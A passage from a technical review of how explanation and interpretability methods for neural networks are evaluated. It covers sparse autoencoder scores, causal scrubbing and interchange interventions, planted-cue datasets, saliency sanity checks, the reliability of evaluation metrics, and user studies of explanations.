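H is the language model's average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next word. H_orig is the loss in a normal run, H* the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and H₀ the loss with all the layer's activations set to zero. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out.

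The formula has the same shape as substitutability with chance subtracted. The normal run is the ceiling, and the zeroed run stands in for chance. But zeroing a layer can leave a network far worse than chance, which makes everything else look good. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3. With these invented numbers, the score depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
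|---|---|---|
| Layer set to zero | 12 | 90% |
| Guessing from overall word frequencies | 7 | 80% |
| Guessing from the previous word alone | 5 | 67% |

A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 words would have a loss of 10.8, so the zeroed network in the first row does worse than guessing uniformly. The damage is also much greater than the 90% suggests. When the loss rises from 2 to 3, the probability the model typically gives the right word falls from about 14% to 5%.

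In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they thought this score was misleading, so they compared GPT-4, with the reconstruction inserted, to language models trained with less compute. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are consistent because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a tenfold gap in compute.

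A perfect score can be uninformative. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything with one feature at a time but explain nothing. Lee and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they split classifiers into parts. They require the parts to overlap little and each to be smaller than the whole network, since otherwise an exact copy of the network would pass.

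SAEBench still uses the zeroed baseline, but loss recovered is only one of its eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types and found that better reconstruction didn't reliably predict better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, were slightly worse than the leading types at reconstruction, but at the usual levels of sparsity they were the best on five of the eight measures, including some that test whether separate concepts have separate features.

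### Random networks and random features

Reconstruction and interpretability scores can also be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but in many settings their autoencoders scored similarly to those for trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. An autoencoder can therefore find an interpretable feature, such as "the word is a number", in the network's activations even if the network doesn't use it.

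Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used real language models and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third version let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four scores:

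| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: can a language model describe a feature and predict when it is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: do a few features identify a known concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: does changing features alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because it could still learn a fair amount. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction. Within that limit, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some useful direction, whereas two random directions in a space of this size (2,304 dimensions) typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, the result shows that severely restricting what an autoencoder may learn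 barely changes the four scores.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so that they could check the dictionary directly. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well on average while missing nearly all the rare features. If a classifier's odd decisions depend on rare features, the average would not show that they were missing.

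In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench scores and advised against using two. Both are computed by deleting the features most closely tied to a concept and checking what a simple classifier can no longer do. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. With 50 deleted, one of them varied by 23% of its average when Chanin changed only the random seed.

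The remaining scores were steadier but often couldn't separate similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and on several scores a different variant came out best each time. Plain reconstruction error was the most repeatable measurement and separated autoencoders best, but Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features.

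### Swapping activations between inputs

A stated hypothesis about what the network uses is easier to test than a whole dictionary. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats such a hypothesis as a claim about which activations an evaluator can exchange without affecting behaviour. If the classifier in the two-cue example uses only the background, its activations for a disc on blue should be interchangeable with those for a square on blue. The evaluator replaces activations with those from random inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe how to do this for every part of a model and for the way the parts combine.

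The choice of score matters here as much as it did for substitutability. Suppose the evaluator takes the two-cue classifier, which is right 90% of the time, and replaces all the activations at one layer with those from another image. That image is chosen at random from those that match the original in every respect that is important under the hypothesis.

| What the hypothesis says matters | Accuracy after swapping | Agreement with the original answers |
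|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 82% |
| Background | 90% | 100% |
| Shape and background | 90% | 100% |

The shape hypothesis is wrong, but it leaves accuracy at 90%. For a disc, the replacement comes from another disc, which has a blue background 90% of the time, so the classifier is right as often as before, though on different images. Only agreement with its original answers reveals the error. Agreement doesn't reveal the error in the last row's hypothesis, which wrongly adds shape, because matching on more than necessary doesn't change the classifier's answers. The test detects explanations that omit information more easily than ones that include unnecessary information, so explainer B would pass again.

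An interchange intervention can catch B. It changes something that should matter and predicts the new answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, give an example from arithmetic. The hypothesis is that a language model adds numbers as children learn to, by carrying the one. To test it, the evaluator:

1. Runs the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and records the activations thought to represent the carry.
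2. Runs the model on 17 + 25, which does need a carry.
3. Replaces the carry activations in the second run with those from the first.
4. Checks whether the model now answers 32 instead of 42.

The score is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. In the two-cue example, the hypothesis that shape matters predicts that importing another image's shape will sometimes change the answer, but it never does.

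Mueller and colleagues used this score to compare ways of locating a concept in the activations. These are some of the results, averaged over layers:

| What the evaluator swaps | Carry in addition (Llama-3.1) | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| Selected single activations | 47% | 63% | 66% |
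| Selected autoencoder features | 38% | 51% | 64% |
| The whole layer at that word | 35% | 44% | 48% |

The same procedure selected the single activations and the autoencoder features, so the comparison between them is fair, and it showed no benefit from the autoencoders. The best score for the carry was only 54%, which suggests that the hypothesis about addition is incomplete or that the method found the wrong activations. Mueller and colleagues leave out every question the model gets wrong, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation accounts for the model's mistakes.

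The benchmark's other half tests circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly do a task by themselves. The evaluator gives all the other components the values they take on a contrasting input, then computes:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. This is loss recovered again with a different measure of performance, and like substitutability it can exceed 100%. On one task, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list circuits with an average of 3.20, or 320%. By removing components that argued for the wrong answer, these circuits favoured the right one far more strongly than the network did. They are good at the task but poor descriptions of the network. The benchmark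 therefore also reports the distance from 1, on which the best methods score about 0.01 to 0.03 for that task and random circuits about 0.7.

Swapping is less prone to unfamiliar activations than inserting a reconstruction, because each component takes a value that it produces for some input. The combination of values may still be unfamiliar, however. For example, a layer that combines the carry from one sum with the digits of another may be in a state that no single sum would cause.

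A more serious objection is that passing the test means nothing if the evaluator can use a mapping of any complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, some such mapping will match any neural network to any algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which assumes that networks store concepts as directions. In the shared task, one team trained more flexible mappings and raised the continent score on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues welcome the gain but ask for more controls, because a flexible mapping may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. L2X's selector did something similar when it classified the digit and passed the answer along.

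### Rebuilding activations from a written description

Since 2026, researchers have also tried replacing the dictionary with ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

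FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The baseline is more sensible than a zeroed layer, and the trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike loss recovered, this score is computed without running the rest of the explained network, so equally large errors get the same penalty whether they are in numbers that determine the answer or in numbers that the later layers don't use. The score also depends on the second copy, which trained alongside the first, so the two could in principle develop a code that only they can interpret.

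Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to test whether they carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. These tests provide better evidence for this than L2X could have.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage on Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. A false claim on the right subject can evidently still help reconstruct the activations.

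Researchers edited descriptions to test whether the explained network uses the information in them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words to match, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the network's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the poem ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is close to an interchange intervention, and it is the best evidence here that a description captured something the network used, though it tests only one idea in the description.

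Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether better reconstruction makes explanations more useful. They trained 12 autoencoders on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and scored the descriptions on several tasks during training. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when the author of a passage had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an investigator are replaced by details that help reconstruct the activations. In the extreme case, a description could repeat the text the model had read, which would allow good reconstruction without showing what the model did with the text.

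One of their tasks was to identify what a decision depended on. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square had marked the right option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. When Qwen chose wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out the cause from the description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They think the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a perfect description of one run couldn't provide that information, and an evaluator would have to change the input and run the model again.

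## How can an explanation be checked when nobody knows the right one?

An evaluator has to know which change to the input should matter, so changing the input and rerunning the network is not enough on its own. Researchers therefore train classifiers on data with a planted cue, so that they know the main reason for the decisions in advance. FakeMNIST, with its ten informative pixels, and DISSECT's coloured scenes are two such datasets.

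### Planting a cue

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests its own method, SCE, and three others on planted cues. Each picture in its Square dataset shows a plain square on a plain background and is defined by four numbers: the brightness of the square and of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends only on whether the square is brighter than a cutoff. But the background's brightness correlates with the square's, and it is easier to learn because the background covers more pixels and its position varies less. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures learned to rely on the background.

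The researchers made the misleading cue large because many explainers penalize large changes, which could bias them towards features that cover few pixels. An explainer with that bias would alter the square and miss the background.

For their other planted cue, they added the copyright tag mentioned earlier to the bottom right corner of CelebA faces so that it correlated with smiling. The tag always looks much the same, unlike real smiles.

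To score the explainers, they compare two rates:

dominant rate = 100 × R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the dominant feature outweighs the competing one in the classifier's decisions, and R_actual is how often the dominant feature changes in the transformed images. Only images that flip the classifier's prediction are included. The last row of the table uses tissue samples from Camelyon17, selected so that the hospital a sample came from correlates with whether it is malignant.

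| Data and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ResNet-18 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 103.9 |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 100 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Tissue samples, ResNet-18 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

DiME flipped the classifier's prediction for 31.9% of the Square pictures, and its score of zero means the background was never what changed. ACE's score of 36.7 means little because it flipped the prediction for only 3.4% of the pictures. SCE flipped the prediction for all of them.

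SCE's score of 103.9 means that it changed the background slightly more often than the background decided the outcome. Since R_actual can't exceed 100%, R_true must have been 96% or less. A score of 100 would be the most accurate, although the paper treats higher scores as better.

It isn't clear which feature counts as dominant in the tagged faces. The paper's example of a dominant feature is one that covers many pixels, which suggests the face, but the planted cue is the tag. High scores in those two rows therefore don't prove that the explainers found the tag.

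The dominant rate also has a blind spot. In the two-cue example, explainer B changes the background every time, as it should, and would score 100 even though it also changes the shape for no reason. The same paper has a second measure that catches this:

sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

Δ lists how much each known factor changed, and the average leaves out the largest change. If explainer A changes the background by 1 and the shape by 0, its sparsity is 1. Explainer B changes both by 1, so its sparsity is 0. On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, DiME's dominant rate was a respectable 74.7, but its sparsity was only 4.3% because the other factors changed almost as much as the one that changed most. SCE's sparsity was 72.5%.

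An ablation on Square shows why a planted cue is useful. Without the parts that keep changes compact, SCE still flipped the classifier's prediction for every picture, and 93.6% of those flips carried over to a distilled copy of the classifier. Both results suggested good explanations, but the dominant rate fell to 25.8, so the background changed in at most about a quarter of the pictures.

The rankings are not very stable. FastDiME nearly fails on Square but comes first on the tagged faces with the ResNet-18. The same team designed the datasets, the measure and the winning method, so a test by another group would be useful.

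### Proving that the classifier uses the cue

Putting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses it, as Hedström and colleagues warned. Datasets such as CLEVR-XAI include reference answers for checking attribution maps, but those answers are wrong for any network that bases its decisions on something else. In the two-cue example, an evaluator who assumed that the classifier used shape would reject the only faithful explanation.

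The remedy is to change the cue, leave everything else alone, and count how often the prediction changes:

effect of a cue = (1/n) · Σ 1[F(xᵢ with the cue changed) ≠ F(xᵢ)]

For the background classifier, this is 100% for the background and 0% for the shape. It is easy to measure on Square, where a program can redraw any picture with one number changed, and on tagged faces, where the evaluator can add or remove the tag. R_true has a similar role in the dominant rate. The evaluator also has to change cues in combination. If a classifier answers "smiling" whenever it finds either a tag or a raised mouth, removing only one from a picture that has both won't change the answer, so testing the cues separately would make each seem to have no effect.

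Another approach is to design a task that a network can solve only by using a known part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, which neither could have done without using the object it was trained to identify. Yona and Greenfeld also pasted together pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of classes. That network was right only about 77% of the time, so we can be less sure what it used.

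In their examples, plain gradient maps and Guided Backprop maps highlighted the correct object, but the researchers judged this by eye. The test also can't show which part of the object the network used.

*XAI-Units* (2025) removes more of the doubt by pairing each dataset with a model that has a known internal mechanism. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test software one function at a time. These behaviours include two features that interact, two that cancel out, and an output that jumps suddenly.

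Success on simple cases may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. In a footnote to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) say they tried to create cases with known correct explanations, using images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results gave little indication of what they later found with more complex ones.

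The size of the planted region matters too. A common score for attribution maps is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the correct region. If that region covers 60% of the picture, a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 60%. Hedström and colleagues disrupted the image or the network and found that scores of this kind react too little. They suspect large regions are the cause, and the scores reacted better on a dataset where the correct region was smaller. Square's large background would therefore be a poor test for attribution maps, though it suits explainers that might favour small changes.

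### Scrambling the classifier

Planted cues require specially trained classifiers. Another check takes less work and can be used on any classifier, but it only shows whether the explanation depends on the classifier at all.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests. In the first, the evaluator replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. In the second, the evaluator shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. For example, if a CT scan's map is the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

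Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, however many layers were random. The researchers compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a blank baseline, so the picture's outline remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

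Yona and Greenfeld object that the choice of task affects the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it, and both might be right. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On that task, Guided Backprop's map for the trained network clearly differed from its map for a random one.

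This shows that Guided Backprop depends on the weights in at least some cases. For ordinary photographs, though, a viewer still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had been trained.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have a more serious complaint. Evaluators often compare the maps with the structural similarity index, where A and B are matching patches of the two maps:

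SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μ terms are means, the σ² terms are variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

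Scrambling part of a network also leaves some of its behaviour intact. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still filter out whatever they filtered out before, such as the plain surface of a lake. In a ResNet, some connections skip the scrambled layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that its outputs still correlated with the originals. In such cases, a faithful explanation should change only a little.

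They also prove that strongly active units tend to stay influential under random weights. If two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output.

On three ImageNet networks, Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP beat the gradient methods in a test that blurred the highlighted regions, whereas the order was reversed under scrambling. This doesn't settle which methods are better, because five of the paper's six authors helped to invent LRP and the blurring test has its own problems with unfamiliar images. The paper's advice to treat scrambling as a pass-or-fail test, without ranking the methods that pass, is still sensible.

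### Scrambling for a generator

Those experiments used attribution maps, but the check can be adapted to boundary-crossing images. For a method such as DiME, which searches for a new image each time, the evaluator can scramble the classifier and run the search again. Väth and colleagues did roughly this with their random network and found that other classifiers accepted some images only because of a helper's gradients.

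Testing ExplainGAN by scrambling the classifier takes more work, because ExplainGAN's generator uses the classifier during training but not when drawing glasses on a new face. Scrambling the classifier after training would affect little except which encoder is chosen for each face, so the evaluator would have to train a new generator for each scrambled classifier.

Random weights are also a poor choice because an untrained network may put nearly every face in one class, leaving the generator with almost no examples of the other. A classifier trained on shuffled labels would avoid this. If a generator trained with that classifier still drew glasses to cross its boundary, the glasses would have come from something other than the classifier.

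ExplainGAN would probably pass, because it sorts its training photographs by the classifier's predictions, and shuffled labels would break the link between those groups and glasses. A harder test is to swap in a classifier that gives mostly the same answers but uses a different cue. In the two-cue example, a classifier that uses shape would replace the one that uses background. Explainer A should switch from changing the background to changing the shape. Explainer B would fail because it would change both with either classifier.

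To avoid rewarding noise, the evaluator should also explain the original classifier twice with different random seeds:

relative change = D(F, G) / D(F, F again)

D is the average distance between two transformed versions of the same photographs, and G is the replacement classifier. A value near 1 would mean that replacing the classifier made no more difference than changing the seed.

### Testing the scores themselves

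Even when nobody knows the right answer, an evaluator can test whether a score is consistent. This is weaker than testing whether it is correct, because a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is still consistent. But an inconsistent score can't be trusted, just like a scale that gives the same person a different weight every minute.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their method from psychological testing, where several raters assess the same people. They treated each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as a rater that ranks attribution methods, and measured the agreement:

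α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Pixel removal, scored by the AOPC, reached at most 0.48 when the rankings included an edge detector, which nearly always ranked low, and at most 0.37 without it. The faithfulness score, which correlates each pixel's importance with the effect of changing it, never exceeded 0.18.

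*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same standard, reasoning that an ideal score would rank the methods identically on every image. That seems too strict, because one method could be better on frogs and another on trucks, and a correct score would then rank them differently on the two kinds of image.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods changed with the order in which they removed pixels. When they removed the most important pixels first, the best method was gradient × input or SHAP, depending on whether they filled the gaps with the average colour or random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, gradient × input ranked last, and the edge detector, which never uses the network, was among the best. Something is wrong with a test of faithfulness that ranks such a method so highly. Rong and colleagues later removed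 much of the conflict between the two orders by blending the filled pixels with their surroundings, so the fill was probably part of the problem. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results only as proof that such scores can be unreliable.

Hedström and colleagues' system, MetaQuantus, tests scores in two ways. A good score should stay about the same when the system makes changes to the image or the network's weights that are too small to alter the prediction. The system also makes disruptive changes, which should lower a good score. For each test, it compares both the distribution and order of the scores, giving four numbers between 0 and 1.

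On ImageNet, one faithfulness score came first among the ten scores tested and another came last. The table shows results averaged over changes to the image and to the weights. The first row gives the calculated result for a score that returns random numbers.

| Score | Tiny change: same distribution | Disruption: different distribution | Tiny change: same ranking | Disruption: lower score | Average |
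|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

In this experiment, Faithfulness Correlation was used to rank three attribution methods before and after a change too small to alter the prediction. A random ranking would put each method in its previous place a third of the time, and Faithfulness Correlation did no better.

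Pixel-Flipping's 0.70 is better than it looks because the realistic maximum for the overall average is about 0.88, not 1. The maximum is lower because the first column reports average p-values, which are about 0.5 when two sets of numbers differ only by chance. Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing.

Larger comparisons also find disagreement. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the M4 benchmark, common faithfulness scores correlate only weakly and can rank the same methods in contradictory orders. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods across six network designs, four datasets and both orders of removal, and found that different settings can produce different rankings. One score in one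 setting is therefore weak evidence that a method is the most faithful.

### What some attribution maps can't reveal

Explanations are hard to check, and some popular ones can't be used to answer certain questions even when the method works exactly as designed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove the second point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

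- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The question is how the model would respond if one input feature changed by up to some amount δ.

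For a model with a single feature, completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the output stays at 0.5 when x changes slightly. The score is 0 if the baseline average is 0.5 and 0.4 if the average is 0.1, even though the model ignores small changes in both cases. Two models could also share a score of 0.4 even if one's output rises at x and the other's falls. The score depends on the model's output far from x, but the user asked about its behavior near x.

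The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around x, with some baseline values outside the range of interest. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x:

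specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. A coin toss gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit.

Explanation methods might do better on real networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of them. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result covers only single-pixel features, whereas checking whether a classifier uses eyeglasses involves hundreds of pixels at once.

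The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution methods. Linear models are an exception because most attribution methods describe them correctly. Plain gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. More information about the data or the training method could also narrow the possible models enough for attributions to be useful.

The most general option is to change the input and run the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature affects the output by at least ε within a range δ, Bilodeau and colleagues try n random values. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, this never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

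sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries are enough for 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several features may act together. For ten pixels, the paper estimates about 20,000 tries for just over 90%. At that rate of growth, a patch of 100 pixels would take around 10⁴⁰ tries, so random search is infeasible for anything the size of a pair of glasses.

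A boundary-crossing image tests the classifier on a single, well-chosen change. If drawing glasses on a face flips the prediction, the classifier responds to that change regardless of how it behaves on distant inputs, and the theorem doesn't apply. To find out whether the frames or the glint on the lenses caused the flip, the evaluator has to draw each one separately and run the classifier again.

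## Do good scores predict that people understand or that models improve?

An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict a classifier's behavior or fix its errors. Researchers have measured both outcomes directly, so we can check whether the explanations with the best scores are also the most useful.

### Predicting what the model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations improve these predictions. One of the five kinds of explanation they tested is based on ExplainGAN and xGEMs. Because their data were film reviews and income records, they wrote a simple version for text and tables. It finds an altered input that crosses the decision boundary with few edits, then shows the edits one by one and how far the model's output leans toward a class after each.

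They gave trained undergraduates two tests:

- **Forward simulation:** Participants study 16 examples with the model's answers, then predict its answers for new inputs. They study the same examples again with explanations added, then repeat the predictions.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** Participants see an input, the model's answer and an altered version of the input, and predict the answer for the altered version. They then read an explanation of the original answer and predict again.

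The model was right on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns group the responses by data and the last two group the same responses by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
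| Boundary-crossing edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor (simple rules) | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Boundary-crossing edits had no clear effect, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect. Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. No group repeated the predictions without explanations, so making them a second time may also have helped a little.

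One failure shows why a boundary crossing can be hard to use. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. When the explanation replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy" and changed two other words, the rating became negative. Participants then had to predict the rating of a version with three different replacements, which called the film "teary". Hase and Bansal note that it is difficult to tell whether the two versions are alike in the ways that matter to the model. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants got 7 of 13 predictions right.

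### Liking an explanation

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model answered as it did. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predict whether a participant answers correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The combined explanations had the second-highest average rating on both kinds of data, but they barely changed accuracy on income records.

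In the two-cue example, people would probably prefer explainer B's images to explainer A's, even though B's are the misleading ones. They would do so because a disc turning into a square looks like a good reason for a new answer, while a disc on a new background doesn't.

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether automated scores predict people's ratings. They made 85 counterfactuals for classifiers of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and presented each as a table with the original case beside the altered one. They recruited 167 people online, and about 24 of them rated each counterfactual for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them. They compared the result with seven scores:

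- **Sparsity:** the number of features that changed.
- **Proximity:** the total size of the change.
- **Closeness:** the distance to the nearest training examples.
- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score:** the explained classifier's probability for the new class, multiplied by a second classifier's.
- **Trust score:** how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.
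- **Completeness:** how much of the importance that SHAP gives to the top five features belongs to features that changed.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six scores had correlations smaller than 0.1, including the oracle score, which resembles the second-classifier tests for images.

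The correlations also depended on the dataset. For mushrooms, several scores correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues infer from this that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease, none was significant.

The direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating. The paper interprets the correlations as if a high number were good, but doesn't mention reversing the scale. This doesn't affect the finding that the overall correlations are weak.

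Combining the scores didn't reliably help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model. The best kind had an average R² of −0.47, which is worse than always guessing the average rating (an R² of 0). For satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the example they show in detail, the best combination used three scores and reached an R² of 0.33, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

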